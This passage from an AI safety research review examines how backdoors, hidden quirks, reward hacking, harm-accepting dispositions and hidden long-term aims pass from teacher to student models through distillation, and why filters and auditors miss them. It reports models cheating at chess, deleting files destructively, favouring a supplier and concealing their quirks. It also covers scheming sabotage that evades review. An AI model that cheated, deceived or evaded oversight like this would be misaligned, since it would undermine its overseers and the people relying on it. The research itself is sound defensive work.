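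Other studies fit this pattern. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary backdoors rarely survive distillation, while specially designed ones can. When the condition occurs in the training prompts, even training on text alone is enough to pass on the behaviour. *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that when the condition was present in 2% of prompts, students showed the triggered behaviour 56.7% of the time after sequence distillation, 61.7% after logit distillation and 89.2% after on-policy distillation.

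### Conditions that pass through number lists

A conditional behaviour can sometimes pass from teacher to student even when its condition never appears in the student's training data. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B teachers to answer in French when a prompt gave a female name and in English otherwise. The students learned only from about 90,000 number lists, which contained no names or French, and the teacher's probabilities for each next token.

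On average, the students answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names, compared with 95.5% for their teachers. The students never did so for prompts with male names or no names. They also answered in French for 20.2% of prompts with female names that were absent from their teachers' training data. They had therefore learned both the behaviour and something close to the general condition that triggers it.

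The effect was fragile. The three students' rates ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%, and one change to which parts of the network were trainable cut the rate to 1% or less. Training on text alone took 4.5 million lists, 50 times as many. The student first answered in French after about 3.4 million lists, reached 17.0%, and fell to 8.5% by the end of training. This is roughly what one would expect if text contains the same signal as the probabilities but with much more noise, though this experiment also used a different teacher.

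The researchers gave that teacher its behaviour by adding a single steering vector to its internal activity on every prompt, so a constant change inside a model can produce a conditional behaviour. The model presumably already distinguished female names from male ones, and the vector only had to connect that distinction to French. Blank and colleagues found that students learn all kinds of steering vectors from a teacher's outputs, even random ones. A conditional behaviour that depends on such a vector could therefore pass to a student much as a favourite animal does.

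Dubiński and colleagues also tested a behaviour that depends on an opportunity. They steered Qwen3.6-27B to cheat at chess against an engine it could beat only by cheating, for example by overwriting the position on the board. They then trained students on 100,000 number lists from the steered model, again with probabilities. The students cheated or tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers did so in at most 7.3% of games, so ordinary damage from training on numbers does not explain the increase.

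Skills can pass too, including some that a single steering vector doesn't fully capture. One teacher learned to count letters in lists of words with 95.2% accuracy. A student trained on the text of its answers to 11,000 unrelated requests improved from 27.3% to 59.8% on the same task. The best steering vector the researchers found reached 48.8%. On counts higher than those in the vector's training, it was never right, while the student was right 11.1% of the time.

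The results were weaker when the student had no such skill to begin with. Another teacher learned to reproduce the outputs of a small random neural network. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text accounted for 38% of the variation in those outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher. A student trained on text instead of probabilities learned to give answers in the right format but accounted for none of the variation. With two other random networks, even students trained on probabilities did slightly worse overall than a simple linear formula.

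### A disposition in ordinary answers

Most backdoor training deliberately trains the teacher to behave normally when the trigger is absent. A disposition acquired in other ways may be less well contained. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, one to accept harm to people for the sake of an objective and the other to avoid it. Both versions then answered ordinary science and technology questions. Tang and Yen kept only questions that all their teachers could answer correctly, and trained students from other model families on the resulting text.

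They tested the students on ManagerBench, in which an AI agent has to choose between its objective and avoiding a stated risk of harm to people. The students' choices moved towards those of their teachers:

| Student | Harm-accepting teacher | Unmodified teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

The figures are the percentage of cases in which the student avoided harm. A third student, Ministral-8B, shifted in the same directions. The harm-avoiding teacher's students also became more reluctant to act when only property was at risk, so part of the change was general caution.

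None of the science questions posed this kind of dilemma, so the training data never showed the behaviour the test measured. Yet the teachers' dispositions slightly affected their wording. At about 2% of positions, the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens. The differing tokens included ordinary words such as "how" and "rather" for the harm-accepting teacher, and "hold" and "outcome" for the harm-avoiding one. When Tang and Yen excluded those positions from training, the gap between the two students shrank by 64% for Granite and 28% for Qwen, compared with excluding the same number of other positions. The remaining gap suggests that less obvious differences also carried some of the signal.

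The transfer between model families is surprising because traits usually pass through number lists only between models with the same starting weights. Ordinary explanations, unlike number lists, might contain differences in reasoning or tone that many models process in similar ways.

The disposition passed more weakly from teachers made from a Mistral model, and Granite students of the different Mistral teachers behaved almost alike. The teachers also had no consistent effect on whether students refused harmful requests. Since the teachers' own refusal rates had not changed significantly either, the students may just have inherited their attitude to trade-offs and not a general disregard for safety.

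### Harmful answers through three training signals

Askin and colleagues separated the topic of a request from the task it sets. They used three topics (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), and trained each teacher on harmful answers in one of the twelve combinations to make it misaligned. Students then learned from these teachers on harmless prompts. For the two methods that use the teacher's text, the researchers first filtered out misaligned responses.

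The students still inherited much of the misalignment. With Llama-3.1-8B, the original model gave harmful answers to 6.7% of test prompts and the teachers to 83.3%. The students gave harmful answers to 57.6% after sequence distillation, 67.2% after on-policy distillation and 71.5% after logit distillation.

On-policy distillation is the most surprising of these, because the student never trained on anything the teacher wrote. The teacher's scores might have reinforced occasional harmful answers from the student, so Askin and colleagues removed those answers before each update, which left 80–85% of the student's responses. The student still became just as misaligned, so the scores on its harmless responses must have been enough to cause the misalignment.

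Tang and Yen also found that a disposition could pass through on-policy distillation, but less strongly than through training on text. With on-policy distillation, the gap between the students of their harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers was 7.4 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.1 for Granite, compared with 27.7 and 23.5 with text. On-policy distillation therefore doesn't always transfer traits more strongly than text does. The two studies differ in several ways, including that only Askin and colleagues' students started from the same model as their teachers.

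Misalignment passed more readily to prompts that shared the teacher's task than to those that shared its topic. If the purchasing model favours Acme whenever it recommends a supplier, the student might therefore show more of this favouritism when it makes recommendations on other subjects than when it summarises Acme's quotes. A test that covers only the original topic could miss the favouritism.

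When Askin and colleagues used mathematics problems as prompts instead, the rate of harmful answers fell to between 24% and 32% for the three signals, even though each pass through the data contained more than six times as many examples. These rates were still well above the original 6.7%.

The choice of teacher affected the student much more than which model wrote the responses. In one Qwen3-14B comparison, students of a teacher trained on harmful medical tutoring gave harmful answers 52.8% of the time on average. The figure was 51.7% when the student matched the same teacher's probabilities on text written by a model trained on harmful sports summaries. When the sports model was the teacher instead, the figures were 16.4% and 12.8%. Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines where misalignment appears, while the data control how much passes to the student.

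Transfer worked better in the reverse direction, from an aligned teacher to misaligned students. All three signals brought the students close to the original model's behaviour. The researchers suggest that extensive earlier safety training makes aligned behaviour easier to restore than to remove.

### Biases that grow in the student

A student can show a bias more often than its teacher, or in more situations. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) trained a Gemma2-9B teacher to insert advertisements for a fictional company called Gibble into otherwise useful answers. They then trained a smaller Gemma student on the teacher's text from ten tasks. On those tasks, the teacher advertised Gibble in 69.2% of answers and the student in 73.6%. On tasks that neither model had trained on, the rates were 5.6% for the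 teacher and 33.4% for the student.

The student's training data probably explain much of this spread. The advertisement appeared in only 0.5% of the teacher's training examples, but in more than two thirds of the answers the student learned from.

The researchers also made a teacher that advertised Gibble only when it summarised product reviews. It did so in 69.4% of review summaries and its student in 76.9%, and neither did so on any other task. Reviews were one of the student's ten training tasks, so the student saw plenty of examples of both the advertisements and the condition that triggered them. The increase from teacher to student is within the variation between runs, but the researchers also found increases in other pairs of models.

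A bias that did not involve a brand name also passed from teacher to student. Another teacher set 76% of its children's poems in the United States when the prompt gave no location, and its student set 89% there. These biases were visible in the training text, and they passed between Gemma and Qwen models in both directions. Distilling on logits instead of text raised the rates by up to about four percentage points.

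### Where a long-term aim falls

An aim can affect a teacher's outputs as a constant bias or as triggered behaviour. The purchasing model might try to make Acme the only supplier by praising its reliability in nearly every email, so that the company gradually comes to depend on Acme. This praise would work like a constant bias, so it would probably pass through all three training signals, including text alone, and might spread to tasks outside purchasing.

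But the student might inherit only the habit of praising Acme, without the aim that would make it act differently in the audit example. Even if a visible bias transfers strongly, that is therefore weak evidence that the aim behind it transferred too.

A more careful model might treat every supplier fairly until someone asks whether to sign a ten-year exclusive contract with Acme, then argue for signing. Dubiński and colleagues give similar examples of misalignment that appears only when there is an opportunity. A model with a secret loyalty behaves well unless it can subtly help a particular person or government, and a reward seeker cheats mainly on tasks where cheating earns a higher score. The researchers studied simpler behaviours because such misalignment is hard to produce and measure reliably.

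If the aim is as well contained as the backdoors in Mansurov and colleagues' experiment, a student trained on the text of routine emails should inherit little of it. Training on the teacher's probabilities for the same emails would be riskier. If even 2% of the emails involve exclusive contracts, Fu and colleagues' results suggest that the student could learn the behaviour from any of the training signals.

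However, an aim can call for different actions in different situations. The purchasing model might need to argue for a contract, delay an order before an audit, or find fault with a rival's bid. A student that has seen only the contract emails could learn to support exclusive contracts without learning to do the other two. To learn the full range of behaviour, it would need either to acquire the aim itself or to see examples of many different opportunities to act on it.

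The backdoor experiments may also understate the risk from a hidden aim. Their teachers were trained to behave normally without the trigger, which probably removed many traces of the backdoor from their ordinary outputs. A teacher that acquires an aim through long-horizon training might never be trained this way. Its aim could then resemble the attitudes to harm in Tang and Yen's teachers, which changed decisions only in certain dilemmas but also affected the wording of ordinary answers. If so, part of the aim could pass to a student through text that contains no obvious opportunity to act on it.

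A teacher that deliberately hides its aim might write exactly the emails a harmless model would write. But it might not be able to match all of the harmless model's probabilities too, so a student trained on the teacher's text might be less likely to inherit the aim than one trained on its probabilities.

Researchers could test these predictions by training two teachers in the same way, except that only one is given a long-term aim, and measuring $D(x)$ on routine emails. They would also need to measure it on text written by the student, because on-policy distillation uses the teacher's probabilities on that text. If the difference were close to zero throughout, little of the aim could pass through any of the three signals. A developer with a single teacher and no knowledge of its aims could not make this comparison.

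## Whether aims that unfold over many steps survive single-step training

Some patterns appear only over a whole conversation. If the purchasing model praised Acme slightly more warmly in each email to the same manager, a student trained on the emails separately would see that some were warmer than others, but not that the warmth increased over time. No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether a student can acquire a long-term aim from such fragments, but two recent studies come close. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, tested whether students could describe their teachers' hidden tendencies, including one that develops over a conversation. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained students on single-turn plans and then let them act for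 up to eight turns.

### Students that describe a pattern they never saw

Prasanna and colleagues used 14 teachers from AuditBench, a set of models that other researchers had given hidden "quirks" to test auditing methods. All 14 are versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. One subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another steers conversations to make the user emotionally attached to it. Those researchers first trained each model on documents about a fictional AI that had the quirk, then trained it not to admit the quirk when asked.

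Each teacher answered general chat prompts with a single reply. The student was the original Llama model, and it learned to match the teacher's probabilities for the 20 likeliest tokens at each position. The researchers then asked it 50 questions, such as what made it different from other AI assistants, and sampled four answers to each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether an answer described the quirk. They repeated this with three system prompts:

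| System prompt | Teachers that described the quirk | Students that described the quirk |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the model only a name | 4% | 16% |
| Mentions a secret goal and asks for openness about it | 7% | 40% |
| Demands that the model state its goal and never deny having one | 22% | 65% |

The figures are average percentages of answers. They measure only what the students said about themselves, because the researchers did not test whether the students acted on the quirks.

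The comparison favours the students somewhat, because the researchers tested each student at 35 points in its training and reported the highest rate. They estimated that the same advantage would have raised the teachers' rate from 22% to about 26%, so it explains little of the gap.

A model that must name a goal may invent one, so the researchers distilled a teacher that had no quirk and compared its student's answers with all 14 quirks. For 12 of the quirks, at most 1.5% of the answers matched. The other two, self-promotion and seeking emotional attachment, each matched 16.5% of the answers. Students whose teachers had those two quirks described them in 97% and 100% of answers.

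One teacher becomes much peppier as a conversation goes on. The training data contained only its first replies, which could be cheerful but could not show the cheerfulness growing. Under the most demanding prompt, its student still described this quirk in over 80% of answers, compared with 22.5% for the teacher. In one answer, the student said it was designed to become more energetic and use more exclamation marks over time. The researchers found six training examples, less than 0.02% of the data, in which the teacher described some other character as growing peppier. Removing them along with other examples did not lower the rate.

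A student can therefore learn about a pattern that spans many turns from single-turn replies. However, Prasanna and colleagues do not report whether the student became peppier during a conversation. The teacher had learned its quirk from written descriptions, so it may have stored the quirk as a fact about itself. That fact is the same in the first reply as in the tenth, so it could pass to a student much as a favourite animal does. To act on it, the student would also have to track how long the conversation had lasted and adjust its tone.

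A capable student might easily learn to become more cheerful over a conversation, since a language model can do so when given a one-sentence instruction. A simple test would be to hold ten-turn conversations with the student, rate the cheerfulness of each reply, and compare the increase with that of a student whose teacher lacked this tendency.

The students described their quirks often, but their descriptions were also less precise than the teachers'. The researchers gave another model randomly selected answers and asked it to work out the quirk. With three answers under the most demanding prompt, it identified at least the general topic 78% of the time for students and 38% for teachers. But with 50 answers, it identified the exact quirk 49% of the time for students and 62% for teachers. For example, students of a teacher that withholds information from people who might harm animals usually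 described a concern for animal welfare but didn't mention withholding information.

A few students described the right behaviour but gave the wrong reason for it. One teacher hides messages about the welfare of AI systems in data it thinks will be used for training. Its student often mentioned putting lists of numbers in its replies, but sometimes explained them as debugging information or as a way to mark its text. Prasanna and colleagues say such errors were rare, but they matter here because a student that included numbers to help with debugging would not share its teacher's aim.

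The teacher that seeks emotional attachment probably comes closest to having a long-term aim, because attachment builds over many exchanges. At its peak, its student described the quirk in every answer. A student that had this aim would choose what to write now for its effect on the user later. For example, it might hold back a compliment that would seem insincere so early in a conversation. The experiment did not test for such choices.

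### Teachers whose students described much less

Prasanna and colleagues obtained far weaker results with a second set of teachers. These had the same 14 quirks, but AuditBench had used a different method, KTO, to train them to hide the quirks. KTO learns from examples of good and bad answers. Under the most demanding prompt, these teachers described their quirks in 0.3% of answers, and their students did so in 7%. For the quirk of growing more peppy, the student's rate fell from over 80% to 10%.

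One possible explanation is that the second method gave the teachers a stronger tendency to hide their quirks, and that the students picked up this tendency before learning much about the quirks themselves. In both sets, some students' rates rose early in training and later fell. With the first set of teachers, this fall largely disappeared if the teachers had never been trained to hide anything, which suggests that students learn about a quirk first and learn to hide it later.

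Prasanna and colleagues prefer another explanation, that the second method damaged the teachers' awareness of their own quirks. A student could then acquire a quirk without being able to describe it. When they used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text, its output identified the quirk 32–41% of the time for the first set of teachers but only 5–6% for the second. The second set also showed their quirks in strange places. One, asked to improve a sentence about a restaurant's prices, also suggested looking into where the restaurant bought its ingredients.

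Both explanations predict fewer descriptions, so the researchers could not decide between them. Either way, a student that doesn't describe a quirk may still have it. A developer who only asked students about their aims could miss an inherited one.

A teacher that plans far ahead would probably resemble the first set more, because it has to be aware of its aim to notice opportunities for pursuing it. In that set, students described a quirk more often when the tool found it more often in the teacher's internal activity, with a correlation of 0.89 under the most demanding prompt. But when the researchers told teachers to think about their goals while writing the training replies, students tended to describe the quirks slightly less often under that prompt. The difference was not statistically significant, but it doesn't support the idea that an aim passes more easily when the teacher is thinking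 about it.

The teachers were also unusually similar to their students, since each was the same model as its student with a modest amount of extra training. A teacher that had gone through long reinforcement learning might differ much more. Transfer to a smaller Llama model with a different starting network was much weaker.

### Students that act for several turns

Dang and colleagues tested behaviour directly. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 150 tasks where deleting something was the right response, such as dealing with an account that posted spam. This teacher then generated short plans for harmless tasks, such as recording the results of a test. The researchers removed every plan that mentioned deletion or named a destructive tool, and trained students from the same original model on the rest. They trained each student on 64 to 245 plans, most only a sentence or two long.

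They then gave the students 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where both destructive and harmless actions were reasonable. In a single-turn version, the student only wrote a plan. In a longer version, it made one tool call per turn for up to eight turns, saw the result of each call, and could look things up freely before making any changes.

The researchers also trained two kinds of control student. One learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The other learned from a teacher that had seen the same 150 tasks in the same format, but with every destructive action replaced by a reversible one, such as archiving a file instead of deleting it. In the longer version, the results were:

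| Model | First action destructive | Something destroyed by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of the reversible-action teacher | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The figures count actions, so they are stronger evidence about behaviour than the quirk students' answers. In the single-turn version, the student of the deleting teacher chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. But the control student, trained from the random-task teacher, also did so 16.4% of the time. Short training plans seem to have taught students to commit immediately to one action, which was sometimes destructive. The effect largely disappeared when students could investigate first.

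Copying the visible actions probably doesn't explain the remaining difference. The plans left in the deleting teacher's data used less consequential tools, on average, than those in the reversible-action teacher's data, so a student that copied these tool choices would have become more cautious.

The size of the effect is uncertain. In the single-turn version, the three students made destructive first choices 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of the time. Retraining the 8.8% student with a single plan removed from its training data raised its rate to 27.8%. An earlier evaluation on only 20 tasks had suggested larger effects.

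A bias in a single choice is enough to produce a destructive ending after eight turns, even without a plan. The student's first action was destructive in about a quarter of episodes, and these probably account for most of the episodes in which it destroyed something. In nearly every configuration, the students also acted destructively on no more than 3% of the tasks that explicitly forbade it, although the rate was 14.1% in one. Their behavior looks more like a changed default than an aim. A student would give better evidence of an aim if it moved a file out of a protected folder so that it could delete the file later, or if it looked for another way to delete a file when the usual tool was unavailable.

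Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher to be destructive only when a task contained a trigger phrase. In three runs, its first action was destructive on 18% to 64% of tasks with the phrase and 6% to 12% of those without it. Its students' rates changed by no more than one percentage point. This fits other evidence that conditional behaviour often fails to transfer through text that lacks the condition. But the teacher had seen destructive actions in only half of its training examples, so the researchers caution that its tendency may have been too weak to transfer.

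In the chess experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, students trained only on number lists also went on to act over many steps. They won 43.2% of games by cheating, about three quarters of the games in which they tried to cheat. The task supplied the goal of winning and the students already had the necessary skills, so they only had to pick up a willingness to cheat from the number lists. To inherit a long-term aim, students would also have to pick up the aim itself, because the prompt would not supply it.

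### Short training that changes long outputs

Other experiments show that the effects of training can extend well beyond the length of the training examples. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, started with a small model before and after reinforcement learning on maths problems. They rewarded a student for each token $v$ according to how much the reinforcement learning had raised its probability in the small model:

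$$r_t(v) = \log \pi_{\text{after}}(v \mid c_t) - \log \pi_{\text{before}}(v \mid c_t)$$

Here $c_t$ is the text so far. The student received immediate credit for each token and none for the tokens that followed, equivalent to a discount factor of zero. The small model had been rewarded for the final answers to whole problems, so the differences in its probabilities contained information about distant success, much as an overseer's approval does in MONA.

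The researchers trained students on responses of at most about 2,000 tokens. They then measured, at each position in 64 much longer texts, how strongly a student favoured tokens that reinforcement learning had made more likely in the small model. After only 40 training steps, the student had shifted towards those tokens at positions well beyond the 2,000-token limit, in texts that ran to about 16,000 tokens. The texts were fixed, so the shift could not have come merely from the student beginning its own answer differently. Students trained on 6,000-token responses shifted further but did worse on competition maths (45.6% correct compared with 48.8%).

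A developer therefore can't assume that training on short responses changes only short responses. But the experiment measured token probabilities and maths scores, and a habit that applies equally at every position, such as a certain style of reasoning, would produce the same result. The student can show such a habit at the ten-thousandth token without having planned ahead.

Habits that show only over a whole task can also pass to a student through token-by-token correction. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) examined on-policy distillation for agents that search and act in simulated environments. The students took about as many turns as their teacher and ran out of turns almost as often. After the researchers corrected the teacher, its student ran out of turns about half as often. But these students practised on tasks with many turns, so they could have learned the teacher's habits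 at every stage.

In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) asked whether students need to see the teacher's reasoning. They recorded teachers carrying out long tasks, such as using everyday apps on someone's behalf, and kept only the actions. They trained students to produce each action with the space for reasoning left empty, then let them reason normally when tested. On the app tasks, a small Qwen student improved from 7.3% to 17.9% with an open Qwen teacher, and to 35.1% with OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.6 Luna. The student's reasoning kept its original style, still beginning with "Okay".

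The actions alone were enough to pass on some of the teacher's ability to complete long tasks. Adding short summaries of the reasoning raised the same student's score further, to 34.5% with the Qwen teacher and 48.2% with GPT-5.6 Luna. If the purchasing model's reasoning mentioned its plans for Acme, deleting that reasoning would not necessarily stop a student from learning to carry out the plans. But the students trained on whole sequences of actions with the earlier steps visible, and their prompts stated the goal. Kopiczko and colleagues measured success at assigned tasks, so their results do not show that a student would adopt a goal nobody had given it.

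An older result also suggests that removing a model's reasoning does not remove the behaviour it supported. The 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents* reported that backdoors could persist through safety training even in models trained to answer directly, using examples with the goal-directed reasoning removed. Those examples still showed the backdoored behaviour itself, however. When Prasanna and colleagues recreated one of the backdoors and distilled the model on data that never triggered it, the student did not acquire the backdoor. Kopiczko and colleagues point to later work in which a reasoning model was trained on narrow examples of bad behaviour with its reasoning switched off. The model became broadly misaligned and remained so when its reasoning was switched back on.

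### When short tasks do not teach long plans

A student may also fail to show a long-term aim because it cannot plan well enough to act on one. In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch in a simulated world where an agent makes items by combining ingredients. Short tasks took up to five steps, middle tasks six to eight, and long tasks at least nine. The researchers gave each model eight attempts at each task and counted the tasks it solved at least once.

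| Training data | Short tasks | Middle tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks only | 93% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Short tasks plus 5% of the middle-length data | 94% | 52% | 1.3% |

The models had learned the individual steps but could not carry out enough of them in sequence. A small amount of middle-length data largely fixed this for middle-length tasks but hardly helped with long ones.

This gives some reason to think that training on short tasks could limit what a student can do. It is less reassuring about ordinary distillation, because the student is usually a language model already pretrained on plans, stories and instructions of many lengths. Men and colleagues trained their models only on the simulated world. The experiment also measured ability, not aims, so a student that failed the long tasks might still have tried to complete them.

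### What a direct test would need

A direct test would start with two teachers trained from the same base model on the same games, where a gain now often causes a larger loss later. One teacher would be rewarded for each move's immediate effect plus its later effects, discounted by γ = 0.9, and the other for the immediate effect alone. Their replies should be as similar as possible in length and format, since Dang and colleagues found that format alone can make a student appear to have inherited a trait. The experimenter should also check that the far-sighted teacher gives up immediate rewards in games it has never played. If it doesn't, it may have learned only habits specific to the training games, rather than a general patience that a student could inherit.

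The training data would consist of single moves where the horizon makes no difference. A far-sighted teacher values an action $a$ in state $s$ at

$$r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward and $V(s')$ is the value of the state that follows. If every available action leads to the same next state, the second term is the same for all of them. Both teachers should then prefer the action with the highest immediate reward. If the far-sighted teacher's student nevertheless turned out to be more patient, the patience must have passed through traces in the outputs other than the choice of move. The experimenter should measure how far the two teachers' outputs differ on these moves but keep the examples where they do, because those differences may carry the trait.

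Another group of students should train on single moves where the horizon does change the best choice, and a further group on complete games. Comparing the groups would show how much of the patience students learn only from visibly far-sighted choices, and how much only from whole sequences of moves. If even the students trained on complete games did not become patient, we could conclude very little from a failure to inherit patience from the neutral moves.

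After training, the experimenter would offer each student a choice between one point now and a larger reward later, in settings unlike the games, such as scheduling repairs or managing a budget. An agent with discount factor γ should wait $d$ steps for $b$ points whenever $\gamma^d b$ is greater than 1. The longest delays it should accept are:

| Type of student | 3 points | 10 points | 30 points |
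|---|---|---|---|
| Same horizon as the teacher (γ = 0.9) | 10 steps | 21 steps | 32 steps |
| Shorter horizon (γ = 0.5) | 1 step | 3 steps | 4 steps |
| No concern for later rewards (γ = 0) | Never waits | Never waits | Never waits |
| Fixed habit of waiting | No limit | No limit | No limit |

A student that had inherited its teacher's horizon would stop choosing the later reward at roughly the same delays as the teacher, while one that merely preferred waiting would keep choosing it even when the delay was far too long to be worthwhile. Real students would choose less consistently than this, so the experimenter would have to estimate each student's horizon from many choices.

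Answers to hypothetical choices provide little evidence about planning, so some tests should require the student to make several unrewarded moves in a row and to find a new route when the usual one is blocked. The experimenter should first check that each student can maximise its total reward when told to. The main tests would omit that instruction and run both with and without the system prompt from training, since some students show a trait only with that prompt.

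The experiment would also need many students. The three students in Dang and colleagues' single-turn test had a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. If both groups varied that much, each would need about 13 students for a 20-point difference to be twice its standard error. The experiment would need several teachers of each kind too, because one unusual teacher could affect all of its students.

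A patient student could wait for rewards without caring which supplier wins, so patience alone is not an aim. A second version of the experiment could use two equally patient teachers, one trained to make Acme the only supplier and the other to do the same for a rival. Their students would learn only from emails that aren't about either company. The experimenter would then use cases like the audit to tell an inherited aim from a liking for Acme.

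A small version of either experiment should need little compute. Dang and colleagues estimate that repeating all their experiments would take about 24 hours on a single graphics processor. The harder part is probably training a teacher that reliably pursues a long-term outcome in new situations.

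## What filtering and rewriting the training data removes

Even if a teacher's outputs contain traces of its aims, the developer decides which outputs the student is trained on. Ryan Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research in 2025, saw this control as the main reason to hope that distillation could remove a powerful model's misalignment while keeping its skills.

### Why distillation gives a developer more control

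When developers first train a powerful model, they have to use whatever data and practice environments make it capable, even if some of them teach it bad habits. Once the model exists, it can easily produce examples of its skills on almost any task. The developer can choose tasks that bring out the skills but not the habits, and discard any examples that still show the habits.

Greenblatt's example is reward hacking. Suppose a model became capable by practising in environments where it often cheated, and the cheating turned it into a schemer. The developer might then train it not to cheat on one set of tasks. The model could still be a schemer, but its answers to those tasks would be mostly honest. The developer would remove any answers that still cheated and train a student model on the rest. If the scheming came only from the cheating, the student might never become a schemer.

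Greenblatt gives two reasons why developers might not be able to filter out the cheating during the original training. A large share of the model's attempts might involve some cheating but still teach it useful things. Reinforcement learning would also reward any cheating that the filter missed, so the model would learn to get past the filter. *Steering RL Training* found that even imperfect monitors could curb reward hacking, though less accurate ones tended to harm the model's coding. In some cases the model learned to exploit flaws in the monitor, as one would expect from Greenblatt's second reason.

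Some bad examples may be too subtle to filter out or rewrite. Greenblatt imagines a series of checks that starts with a cheap AI model and ends with human reviewers, but a scheming teacher could sabotage alignment research in ways that none of them would notice. The developer might then ask the student whether the examples contain sabotage. The student is too weak to understand the sabotage at first, but it has to understand it by the time it can imitate it. In between, it might know what is wrong with the examples but not yet be misaligned enough to lie about them. In a study by Prasanna and colleagues, some students described their teachers' hidden quirks more often early in training than later, which suggests that such a period could exist.

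Training on harmless examples may also be enough to rebuild the teacher's internal structure in the student, in which case a filter would have no harmful examples to remove.

The student might also become misaligned for the same reason its teacher did, rather than because of the data. Perhaps any training that produces a very capable AI that appears to behave well tends to produce a schemer. If so, Greenblatt thinks there might be little anyone could do about it. No experiment described here tests this possibility, because the researchers all gave their teachers a trait on purpose.

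### Honest answers that teach cheating

*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) describes an experiment close to Greenblatt's example. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with a set of tests, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating that test as a special case. A system prompt told the model to do this if necessary, and it cheated in 28% of its answers. The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem, kept only honest ones, and trained the original model on them without the instruction to cheat. In effect, the teacher and student were the same model with and without that instruction.

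The student cheated significantly more than before on new problems of the same kind, and nearly as often as a model trained in the ordinary way on answers that all involved cheating. When the researchers used the same prompt to write the answers and to train on them, the honest answers reduced cheating, as expected.

The filter checked only the final programs, but the answers also contained reasoning. In 32% of the answers the model stated an intention to pass the tests, and in 20% it noticed that one of the tests was wrong. Training on this reasoning seems to have made the student more likely to consider cheating. The same answers also produced more cheating in other OpenAI models than ordinary training data did, so the effect was not purely subliminal.

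A developer could make the same mistake with the purchasing model in the earlier example by discarding every email that recommended Acme but keeping reasoning about how to help Acme. A stricter filter might solve this problem, but in other experiments, removing every visible example of a trait did not stop its transfer.

### Removing every visible example

In the quirk study, the share of training examples that openly showed the quirk ranged from about 0.01% for one teacher to over 80% for a teacher that flatters its users. Students described their quirks more often when such examples were common, so they might simply have learned from those examples. To test this, Prasanna and colleagues had a language model label every example, told it to flag doubtful cases, and removed everything it flagged. They trained students on the remaining text alone, without the teacher's probabilities, because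 those could have revealed what the filter had removed.

The students described their quirks about as often as students trained on the unfiltered text, so the visible examples were not their main source of information. The researchers suggest that when a quirk often shows in a teacher's answers, it is also more active inside the teacher and leaves more traces in its other answers. This experiment measured only the students' descriptions of themselves.

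Dang and colleagues measured what student models chose to do. Their keyword filter had already removed openly destructive plans, such as one that deleted an incident review file when asked to record the review's outcome. They then added a language-model auditor instructed to flag any plan that even hinted at disposing of something. In a small trial, it flagged all five plans that described destruction without using the keywords and passed all three harmless ones.

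The auditor removed only one of 1,200 plans, and transfer did not fall. The students chose a destructive action first 41.8% of the time after the audit, compared with 35.5% before. All of the increase came from the one student whose training data had changed, and results varied widely between training runs, so the increase doesn't mean the auditor made things worse.

### How a filter can add information

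A filter can reveal something about the teacher through which examples survive. Let $p(x)$ be the share of prompts of type $x$, and $a(x)$ the fraction of the teacher's answers to them that pass the filter. After filtering, that type makes up a share of

$$p'(x) = \frac{p(x)\,a(x)}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,a(x')}$$

Suppose half of the purchasing emails deal with invoices and half with the choice of a supplier, and the filter removes any email that praises Acme. It removes almost none of a neutral teacher's emails, so that teacher's student still sees about equal numbers of both kinds. A teacher that favours Acme keeps all its invoice emails but loses 80% of its supplier emails, which then make up only 17% (0.1/0.6) of the data. Its student sees few examples of fair supplier recommendations, and those may be unusual, such as orders for something Acme doesn't sell. An auditor that reads one email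 at a time cannot detect the teacher's bias, because each remaining email is harmless and the bias affects only the mix.

Something similar may have happened in the agent study. The keyword filter removed 84%, 39% and 68% of the plans from the three deleting teachers, but at most 3 of 400 from each control teacher. The surviving plans covered 22, 52 and 38 of the original 60 prompts. Among the three deleting teachers, those that lost more plans had more destructive students. Heavier filtering was also associated with more destructive students in eight of ten conditions.

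This pattern could be due to chance (p = 0.109). It could also arise even if the filter contributed nothing, because a strongly biased teacher would have more plans removed and would pass on more of its bias. With larger models, the filter kept most of the data and the bias still transferred, so transfer does not require heavy filtering.

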